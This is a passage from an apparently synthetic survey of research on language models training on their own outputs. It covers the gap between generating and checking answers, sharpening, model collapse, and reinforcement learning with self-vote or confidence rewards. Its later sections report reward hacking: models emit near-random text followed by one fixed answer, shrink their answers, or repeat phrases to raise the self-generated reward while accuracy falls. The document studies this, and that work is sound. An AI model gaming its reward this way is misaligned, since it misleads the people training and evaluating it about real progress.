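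Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and accepts 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 54 right and 20 wrong. Accuracy among these is 73%, so the gap is 13 points. For accuracy $p$ and acceptance rates $a$ for right answers and $b$ for wrong ones, the gap on a single question is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

This gain is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if the model's answers are always right or always wrong, however well it checks them. Because an accurate model has little room to improve, Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the gain still possible. In the example, the relative gap is 13 out of 40 points, or about 32%.

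On GSM8K, they measured the gap for 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. There were four ways of checking:

- comparing the probabilities of the words "Correct" and "Incorrect"
- a short written justification followed by a yes-or-no verdict
- a short written justification followed by a score from 1 to 10
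- a knockout tournament between answers

The table shows results for the 1-to-10 score, with answers kept if they scored at least 8. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.64 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.57 | 0.97 | 1.79 |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.42 | 3.44 | 12.22 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.19 | 0.64 | 1.58 |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.82 | 2.78 | 9.96 |
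| Qwen-2 7B | 76.42 | 1.97 | 13.73 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.69 | 2.08 | 14.34 |

Within each family, the relative gap generally grew with pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on a model's initial training. Song and colleagues conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They call the growth monotonic, but in the Qwen-1.5 family the 7B model had a smaller relative gap than the 4B model (5.5% and 6.9%). The absolute gap showed no clear trend. They also write that the smallest models can't improve themselves, but this depends on the method of checking. Three small models gained less than a point each with written justifications, while Qwen-2 0.5B gained more than three points when the check compared the probabilities of two words.

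A larger checker increased the gap for a given model, but a given checker helped larger models less, presumably because their mistakes were harder to spot. A model that improves at answering therefore also needs to improve at checking to keep the same gap.

On some tasks there was almost no gap to begin with. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and checking its answers changed this by less than half a point. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the right answer either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, only a few of the largest models benefited from checking, even though a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and filtering raised this by 17 points, while the 7B model gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that pretraining data contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of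 people checking sudoku.

### Saturation after two or three rounds

Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, each on the GSM8K answers it had accepted, and repeated the cycle. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this took four rounds. When the 7B model checked its answers by comparing the probabilities of the two words, the gap closed after one round.

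Accuracy after the first round was misleading for the two smaller models. It rose by more than the gap could explain because the models had learned to state their answers in the format that the scoring program required. Measuring the gap before training separates these formatting gains from gains due to better selection of answers.

Variety fell as the rounds went on. The share of questions with at least one right answer in $k$ attempts (pass@k) rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. A simple case with two questions shows how both can happen. On the first, the model starts at 60% accuracy and accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. On the second, it starts at 30%, and a tempting mistake fools it, so it accepts only 50% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If training reproduces the filtered answers perfectly and the checking habits stay the same, three rounds give:

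| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on first question | 60% | 73% | 83% | 90% |
| Accuracy on second question | 30% | 19% | 12% | 7% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Average pass@10 | 99% | 94% | 86% | 75% |

With more rounds, accuracy approaches 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. Average accuracy can never exceed 50%. The gap disappears because neither question still has a mix of right and wrong answers to filter.

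Song and colleagues' experiment with the 7B model supports this explanation. Pass@k no longer fell when they filtered the model's answers with the answer key, but it still fell when they used the 72B model as the checker. A better checker makes fewer mistakes, but repeated training can still concentrate the model's answers on the mistakes that remain.

Different checks make different mistakes, so combining them helps. The best single check gave Qwen-2 7B a gap of 4.66 points, and keeping only answers that passed three checks raised it to 5.46. These figures come from one round of filtering, so they don't show whether combining checks would delay saturation.

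### Sharpening: gains without new information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that a model can't learn anything new about the world by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that accuracy still rises because the model already contains better answers than it usually gives, but needs computation to find them. Self-training does this computation in advance, so the trained model can give the better answer straight away.

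For example, suppose a model starts its response with token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time. After A, three endings are equally likely, so each complete response has a probability of 0.20. After B, one ending follows 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, starts with A and therefore misses the most likely complete response. Finding the most likely response is computationally intractable in the worst case, but calculating the probability of any given response is easy. In this sense, even a simple language model can be better at checking than at generating.

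Audrey Huang and colleagues define *sharpening* as any process that moves a model towards the responses to which it gives the highest scores itself. Their theorems use the simplest such score, the log-probability of a response under the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Let $y^\star(x)$ be the likeliest response to prompt $x$. A trained model $\hat\pi$ counts as sharpened, with tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, if

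$$\Pr_x\big[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

It gives the most likely response a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. In practice, a $\delta$ just below one half is enough. If a response has more than half of the total probability, each of its tokens has more than half of the probability at its step, so greedy decoding finds the response.

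The cost of getting there depends on how often the original model already produces the likeliest response. The *coverage coefficient* measures this:

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

The fraction is the average number of samples needed for $y^\star$ to appear. It is about three for the response with probability 0.36, and a million for a long response with a one-in-a-million chance. Audrey Huang and colleagues prove that any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon^2$. They also prove that a simple method comes close to this minimum. It samples many responses to each prompt, keeps the most likely one, and fine-tunes the model on it. The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the distribution of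 the kept responses.

Reinforcement learning can reach the same result. With $\log\pi_{\text{base}}$ as the reward, the usual objective has the solution

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. The guarantee for this version also requires the most likely response to lead the others by a fixed margin. However, a variant that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid depending on coverage if the family of models has a simple enough structure.

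These theorems prove that training can reach the most likely response, but not that this response is correct. To test whether it is, Audrey Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per question from a range of models on mathematics, logic and science tasks, and kept the most likely one. This method was more accurate than a single random sample for every model and task, but it improved on greedy decoding only in some cases. It failed when the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative, or when the most likely responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. Majority voting, which scores a response by the total probability of all responses with the same final answer, generally gave larger gains.

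They then fine-tuned models on the most likely responses in four cases where the selection had worked especially well. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on MATH, 12% on a logic test and 2% on GSM8K, and by 9% for Mistral-7B on MATH. Training can therefore capture the gain from selection, but these figures come from the best checkpoint in each run and may overstate how much of it to expect.

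The reinforcement-learning formula also suggests what further rounds would do. With $\beta=1$, applying it again to each new model squares the odds every time, so the answer that started at 60% goes to 69%, 84% and 96%. If the right answer was the one that started at 40%, each round makes the wrong answer more likely. Only a change in how the model scores its answers could make it favour the other one.

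### Rising accuracy, falling variety

An answer key keeps a model from training on wrong final answers, but it doesn't preserve variety in every sense. Wu, Li and Liu (2024) studied this in *Progress or Regress?*, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. After initial fine-tuning on the datasets' own answers, each model wrote 50 answers per question. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on right answers, used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, or alternated between the two. They describe the process as free of external signals, although it relies on the answer key to identify the right answers.

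Single-answer accuracy rose in every case. With the best method, Mistral-7B went from 61.8% to 72.8% on GSM8K and from 11.6% to 17.6% on MATH, but only from 35.2% to 37.0% on the programming problems. Even with an answer key, accuracy generally levelled off or dipped slightly after four or five rounds.

Wu and colleagues then took the problems that Mistral-7B solved in later rounds but not after the initial fine-tuning, and let the initial model try each one up to 64 times. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the later rounds taught the model to select answers it could already produce, which fits the sharpening account. The evidence is weak for the common-sense test, because 64 random guesses among five options would almost certainly include the right one. It is stronger for mathematics, where the answer can be any number.

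The model's answers, both right and wrong, also became more alike in their wording, their meaning and the equations they used. This can be consistent with the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which an answer key prevented the loss of variety, because they measured variety by pass@k, which only records whether any of k answers is right. If a model used to solve a problem in four ways and now solves it in one, its pass@k doesn't fall.

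Narrower answers might matter on unfamiliar problems. Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which come in five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the alternating method made accuracy on these problems worse. DPO improved it, but widened the difference between the easiest and hardest levels, which they measured as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy on level 1}-\text{accuracy on level 5}}{\text{accuracy on level 1}}$$

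They interpret this as improvement on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the measure can rise without accuracy on hard problems falling. If accuracy on level 1 goes from 40% to 50% while level 5 stays at 10%, the measure rises from 0.75 to 0.80. The result shows that DPO helped more with easy problems, but the measure alone can't show that it reduced accuracy on hard ones.

### Model collapse in a small example

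If a model trains on its own unfiltered text, variety can disappear by chance. Suppose a collection of 100 sentences has 90 about dogs, 9 about cats and 1 about otters. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 100 new sentences, the next model learns from those, and so on. The chance that the first model writes nothing about otters is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model gives otters a probability of zero, and no later model can bring them back. If the first model writes two otter sentences instead, the chance of losing otters in the next round is still 13%.

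Averaged over many repetitions, the otters' share stays at 1%. This agrees with the earlier result that training on a fair sample of a model's own outputs has no effect on average. But in any single run, the share drifts up and down until it reaches zero or 100%, where it stays. Otters disappear in 99% of runs and cats in 91%. Every run ends with all sentences about the same animal, usually dogs, though the process doesn't favour them.

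Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast models collapse. The models forget a word after a time roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original text. For a normal distribution estimated from $n$ samples per round, the spread shrinks to zero after roughly $n$ rounds.

Researchers call the loss of variety and accuracy over successive models *model collapse*. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that the rare parts of the original distribution disappear and that the models drift towards poor approximations of it. These rare parts may include minority groups, and *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites research in which feedback loops harmed the representation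 of such groups most. Standard validation measures can also miss the start of collapse. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), the range of a model's predictions narrowed well before those measures got worse.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In the otter example, each model learns only from the previous model's sentences. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that this is unrealistic because new text on the internet joins the old text instead of replacing it. They compared the effects of replacing the old text and adding to it, using TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, they trained a new model of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch and had it write a new collection of the same size.

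When each new collection of stories replaced the last, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original stories. By the eighth round, the largest model was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones instead, the models' predictions stayed as good as at the start or improved. The larger amount of data doesn't explain this, because the models still got worse, though more slowly, when an equally large collection of purely model-written stories replaced the old ones.

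A simple linear model explains all three results. Each round of sampling adds some random error. If the new data replaces the old, these errors add up to a total proportional to the number of rounds, $n$. If the data accumulates, the text from round $i$ makes up only about $1/i$ of the collection, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as $1/i^2$. The sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6\approx1.64$. For the large model-written collections, the contributions shrink only as $1/i$, so their sum keeps growing, roughly as $\log n$.

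Accumulation did not fully prevent degradation in image models. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on photographs of faces, and with replacement the models eventually produced only one kind of face. With accumulation, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation produces a worse final model than training only on real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

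Part of this dispute is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a process avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit. By that definition, a series of models can avoid collapse even if none of them is better than the first.

### Recursive pretraining with OLMo-2

Small models trained from scratch might be a poor guide to large ones, so Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used OLMo-2, a family of open models whose original training text is public. In each round, a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. It generated each passage either without a prompt or as a continuation of 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, in percent.

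| Model | Tokens of original text in prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The average fell in every round of every run. The models also became worse at predicting their original training text, apart from a temporary improvement in the 13B model after one round with empty prompts. Filtering did not help much. Nakamura and colleagues sorted the 7B model's passages by how well the model predicted them and trained on one third at a time, but no third raised the average above the starting score.

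To check whether any further training would have done the same damage, they also trained the models on a billion tokens from the corpus used in the next stage of OLMo-2's original training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 and the 13B model's stayed at 65.3, so the generated text was the problem. GPT-4o chose original text over the 7B model's unprompted text in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. A measure of variety, by contrast, had no consistent relationship with the benchmark scores.

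Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on "external intelligence" that people supply through prompts, filters and choice of tasks. Their experiment shows that unselective training fails, but it included none of the successful methods, so it can't show why those work. The losses were also mild, at most 2.2 points over three rounds. Training started from each model's existing parameters and used relatively little new text, which probably made the decline slower than in experiments that train from scratch.

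### When does fresh data prevent collapse?

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive exact conditions for a very simple language model, which estimates how often each token follows a given context by counting. In round $t$ it learns from $n_t$ examples. A fraction $\alpha_t$ of them are new and come from the true distribution, and the previous model generates the rest. The error $R_t$ is the expected squared distance between the estimated and true proportions, and it follows the rule

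$$R_t=\frac{n_0R_0}{n_t}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n_t}\right)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1}$$

The first term is the random error from drawing a new sample. The second is the error inherited from the previous model, which fresh data reduces. If $n_t$ is always $n$ and $\alpha_t$ is always $\alpha$, the error settles at

$$R_\infty=\frac{R_0}{1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)(1-\alpha)^2}$$

With 100 examples per round and no fresh data, the final error is 100 times the first model's. With 10% fresh data it is about 5 times the first model's, and with 50% about 1.3 times. If every round uses the same amount of data, no later model has a smaller expected error than the first.

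Improvement requires the dataset to grow. If $n_t$ grows without limit and the fresh fraction $\alpha_t$ stays above some minimum, the error goes to zero. This can happen even if the fresh fraction shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough and the dataset grows fast enough, for example when $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $1/t$ and $n_t$ to $t^2$. Better estimates are unsurprising because the total amount of real data also grows in these cases, but the result shows that the error can go to zero without labels showing which examples are real.

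If each round adds the same number of examples, accumulating old data without adding fresh data keeps the error below about 2.6 times its initial value. It brings no lasting improvement, because the error eventually rises towards its limit. Bakshi and Chakraborty found a similar pattern with a small GPT-2 model trained on film plots. Training only on generated plots sharply reduced performance, accumulation kept it roughly level, and one of two mixtures with new human-written plots improved it. Their description is inconsistent about which one.

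### What carries over to filtered training

Studies of model collapse measure how well a model still matches its original data. Filtered self-training is meant to change the distribution, and losing rare answers is useful when those answers are wrong. The formulas for how fast error grows and the scores from the OLMo-2 experiment therefore don't apply to self-rewarding or majority voting.

Models trained on their own answers can also lose rare outputs by chance. If a model gives the right answer to a hard question 5% of the time and writes ten answers, there is a 60% chance that none of them is right. Filtering with an answer key then leaves nothing to train on, so the model learns nothing from the question in that round. If the model judges its own answers instead, it may train on a wrong one, which makes the right answer even rarer. Keeping old data helps less here than in pretraining because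 the old answers to such a question are also mostly wrong.

Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove a more general result. Suppose a second dataset depends on the truth only through the first, as it does when a model generates it without outside help. Then for any estimate based on the second dataset, some estimate based on the first alone is at least as good. Averaging the later estimate over all the datasets the model might have generated gives such an estimate, because averaging can't increase the expected error when the loss is convex. The result applies to filtering by majority vote or self-assigned grades, but not to filtering by an answer key, which brings in new information about the truth in every round.

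Self-training with such a vote can still improve a model, because the theorem's baseline is the best possible use of the original data, which pretraining rarely achieves. Sharpening can therefore help, but only until the model makes full use of what it already contains. Training past that point can make the model worse. When reinforcement learning rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer, the reward can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall.

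## Rewards from the model's own agreement and confidence (2025 to 2026)

In most of the experiments described so far, a model wrote a large batch of answers, trained on them and repeated the cycle a few times. From 2025, researchers ran this cycle as reinforcement learning. The model answers a small batch of questions, a program calculates a reward from how much the answers agree or how confident the model was, and the model is trained for one step before the next batch. A run can have more than a thousand of these short rounds. This is called *label-free reinforcement learning* when the reward uses no correct answers from outside.

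### Rewarding agreement

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the majority vote into a reward. The model writes several solutions to a question, and each one gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, then computes each solution's *advantage* by subtracting the mean reward for that question and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of ten solutions match the majority, each of those has an advantage of 0.82 and each of the other four has −1.22. Training makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all ten agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect.

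In 2022, the training data came from a single vote by the original model. In TTRL, the current model votes again at every step, so the target answers can improve or get worse as the model changes.

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without their answers. The table shows percent accuracy on each test before and after training on it. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a sample of problems from the MATH dataset, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

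| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

Some of this gain probably came from learning to finish an answer within the token limit. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the easiest of the five MATH levels, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% and the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the original responses may have been cut off. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

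On AIME, the majority vote was right for only 37% of problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". When a model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them still correctly get a reward of 0 even if the majority answer is wrong. But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. If a wrong answer wins the vote with 17% of the solutions and 5% are right, 78% of the rewards are correct, but training reinforces only wrong solutions.

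*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* used the same reward under the name SRT, for self-rewarded training, and trained on larger problem sets separate from the tests. At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 competition problems, SRT at first matched training with true answers and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model.

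As accuracy fell, the vote reward jumped and the model diverged abruptly from the original. It wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. Identical answers always match the majority, so this earned the full reward. Researchers use the term *training collapse* for cases where accuracy falls while the self-generated reward keeps rising.

### Rewarding confidence

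Unlike a majority vote, a model's confidence can be calculated for any text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards *self-certainty*. Let $\pi_t$ be the model's distribution over the next token at step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, and let $U$ give every token in the vocabulary $V$ the same probability. Then

$$r_{\text{SC}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\pi_t)=-\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,\pi_t(v)\big)$$

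The reward is zero if the model finds all tokens equally likely, and it grows as the distribution becomes more uneven. Other methods use different measures of the same thing:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | $-\frac1T\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ |
| Trajectory-level entropy | $\frac1T\log\pi(y\mid x)$ |
| Probability | $\pi(y\mid x)$ |

$H(\pi_t)$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is low when one token has most of the probability. Trajectory-level entropy, despite its name, is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote.

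Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with three different rewards. The last two columns show results on programming tests, which the training did not cover. All figures are percentages.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
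| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" describes Intuitor as matching training with true answers on mathematics, although it scored two to three points lower. Its advantage on programming is more striking, and the paper attributes it to a reward that covers the whole response, not just the final answer. Learning to write in the expected format also played a part, most clearly in the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before training, that model repeated itself and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. Intuitor raised the score to 71.1%.

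### What voting does to a single problem

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the vote reward does if every step is carried out perfectly. ("Unsupervised RLVR" is another name for label-free reinforcement learning.) Let $p$ be the total probability of all solutions that end in the majority answer. The exact solution of the reinforcement-learning objective multiplies the probability of each of these solutions by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything to sum to one:

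$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

Dividing this by $1-p_{\text{new}}$ gives a simpler rule for the odds:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta=1$, each ideal step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three steps, whether or not it is correct.

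A real training step moves only part of this distance, but in the same direction. He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 solutions per step to make the vote reliable. Over 50 steps, the majority answer's share of the solutions rose from 7%–15% to 98.5%–99.8%, and each problem kept the same majority answer throughout.

The steps compound because each one starts from the latest model. In theory, a KL penalty for moving away from the original model would stop this. With $\beta=1$, the answer in the example could never get past 0.64. But experiments use much smaller penalties. He and colleagues tested $\beta=0.005$, which lets the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, so in practice there is no limit. This may be why the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

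Accuracy can rise above the original model's voting accuracy, and in longer runs it falls far below where it began. The derivation explains neither result because it treats each problem separately. Under that assumption, every problem would settle on its original majority answer, and accuracy would rise to the original model's voting accuracy and stay there. He and colleagues report that a vote over 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time. They name the test as AIME 2024, but the second figure is the published TTRL result for AMC.

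### Rise and fall in longer runs

He et al. studied this drop in accuracy most systematically. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, with 64 problems per step and eight solutions to each, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. With the vote reward, the model at first matched or slightly exceeded the same model trained with true answers. Later, the vote reward kept rising while test accuracy fell.

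They then varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem for five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, the two entropy rewards and probability. More solutions make a vote more reliable, but they also made the model collapse sooner. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions and within 220 with 16. With eight or fewer, it did not collapse during the first pass through the data. Even when the researchers combined all the settings that had helped, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

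The five rewards failed in three ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly. The probability reward made answers ever shorter, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below one. The two entropy rewards made the model repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict and raises the average confidence.

He et al. call collapse inevitable, which goes somewhat beyond their results. With self-certainty as the reward, the model stayed stable regardless of how many solutions it wrote per problem, but it barely improved. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been fine-tuned on worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout the run. Llama models collapsed much sooner, the base version by step 40.

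To see what happens to individual answers, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely, as the 2024 theory of sharpening predicts.

Training on one problem can still affect others. The researchers chose six problems on which the most confident solution was usually wrong and trained the model on each alone. Its answers to two problems outside the training set nevertheless changed from wrong to right. These were favourable cases, because they were the same two problems on which its answers had improved when it trained on them directly.

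*No Free Lunch* (He et al., 2025), which compares three confidence rewards, explains the rise and fall differently. It attributes the early gains to learning the right output format, and the later losses to suppressing the uncertain linking words that let a model change direction in its reasoning. Under this explanation, models with more varied output should do better, but in the paper's experiments the base models had more varied output than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner.

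### Small sets are safer

Collapse also depended on how many different problems the model trained on. He and colleagues took samples of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained for 600 steps on each. With 128 problems or fewer the model remained stable, and with 512 or more it always began to exploit the reward. The model saw each problem about 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so repetition was not the cause.

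This helps explain why TTRL, which was tested on small sets of problems, appeared stable. In the same study, training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy without a collapse. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* had reported a similar result on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. It suggests that a model soon agrees with itself on such a small set, after which the advantages are zero and training effectively stops.

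Training can remain stable even when the votes are wrong, as He and colleagues found using 32 problems on which the original majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes were right, but accuracy on AIME and AMC had still risen. They attribute the stability to local overfitting, in which the model memorises the 32 wrong answers without changing how it handles other problems. That does not explain the rise in accuracy, though better formatting might. Some Qwen models also improve even with random rewards.

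The time until collapse may help predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training with true answers. He and colleagues define the *collapse step* as the point at which fewer than 1% of the vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from three families, a later collapse went with a larger gain, and the collapse step predicted that gain better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did. Measuring it also took less than a fifth of the tokens needed to train all seven models with true answers. They say that the measure needs no answer key, but their definition requires one to compute the true rewards. The sample of models is also small.

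### Did the self-checking test use an outside scorer?

He and colleagues argue that it is better to use tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding one. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed an expression, then followed a checklist to judge whether it was correct. Rewarding the model based on this judgment worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B rose from above 60% to over 80%, and the model did not collapse.

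The training reward in this method was probably the model's own verdict, though the paper does not say so clearly. The researchers call that verdict the proxy reward used in training, and they compare the method with a separate run that used true rewards. They also report that the accuracy of the reward dropped around step 200 before recovering to just above 50%, whereas a program that checks arithmetic would have been right every time. However, the paper lists the method among those with external rewards and says that a "ground truth scoring function" computed the reward scores. Taken literally, that would make the result ordinary training with a correct outside check, but the scoring program was probably used only to measure accuracy.

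On that reading, self-judging worked in the test on one kind of puzzle. The outside help was the checklist. The base model succeeded with only one of its two wordings, while the instruction-tuned model succeeded with both.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Two papers from October 2026 address what the single-problem derivation does not explain. Both start from the fact that a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem changes its answers to others.

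*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the early success. Each problem in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's parameters, and training adds these together. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

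For $B$ gradients of equal length $s$, with an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs, the length of the sum is

$$s\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\rho\big)}$$

If the directions are unrelated, $\rho=0$ and the length of the sum grows only as $\sqrt B$, like a random walk. If $\rho$ is even slightly positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to $B$. In Qwen3-4B-Base, gradients based on true answers had an average cosine of about 0.022 on problems where the majority was right. The gradient errors caused by voting had an average cosine of about 0.0004, no more than a random reward would give. Over 256 problems, the true-answer gradients add up to 41 times the length of a single gradient, and the voting errors to only 17 times. The total error is smaller still because the vote is wrong on only some of the problems.

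In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them. Across five models, the vote-based update and the update from true answers had the same average direction, within the margin of error.

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately added errors to the true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the direction of the update unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule based on response length reduced the update's cosine with the correct direction to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. Self-certainty, which favours a certain kind of response on every problem, had a cosine of 0.90. This fits the finding that a confidence reward can be exploited through length and repetition.

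This account covers only the start of training, because Wilson and colleagues followed their runs for 20 steps. By then, voting accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on votes and to 84.5% with rewards based on true answers. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than in a random walk. Wilson and colleagues expect trouble when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, whereas in He and colleagues' experiments the small sets, repeated many times, were the safe ones.

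### How problems pull one another towards the same answer

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the collapse and for its dependence on the number of problems. The model is deliberately simple. Each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and $z_i$ is the log-odds of one of them:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v$$

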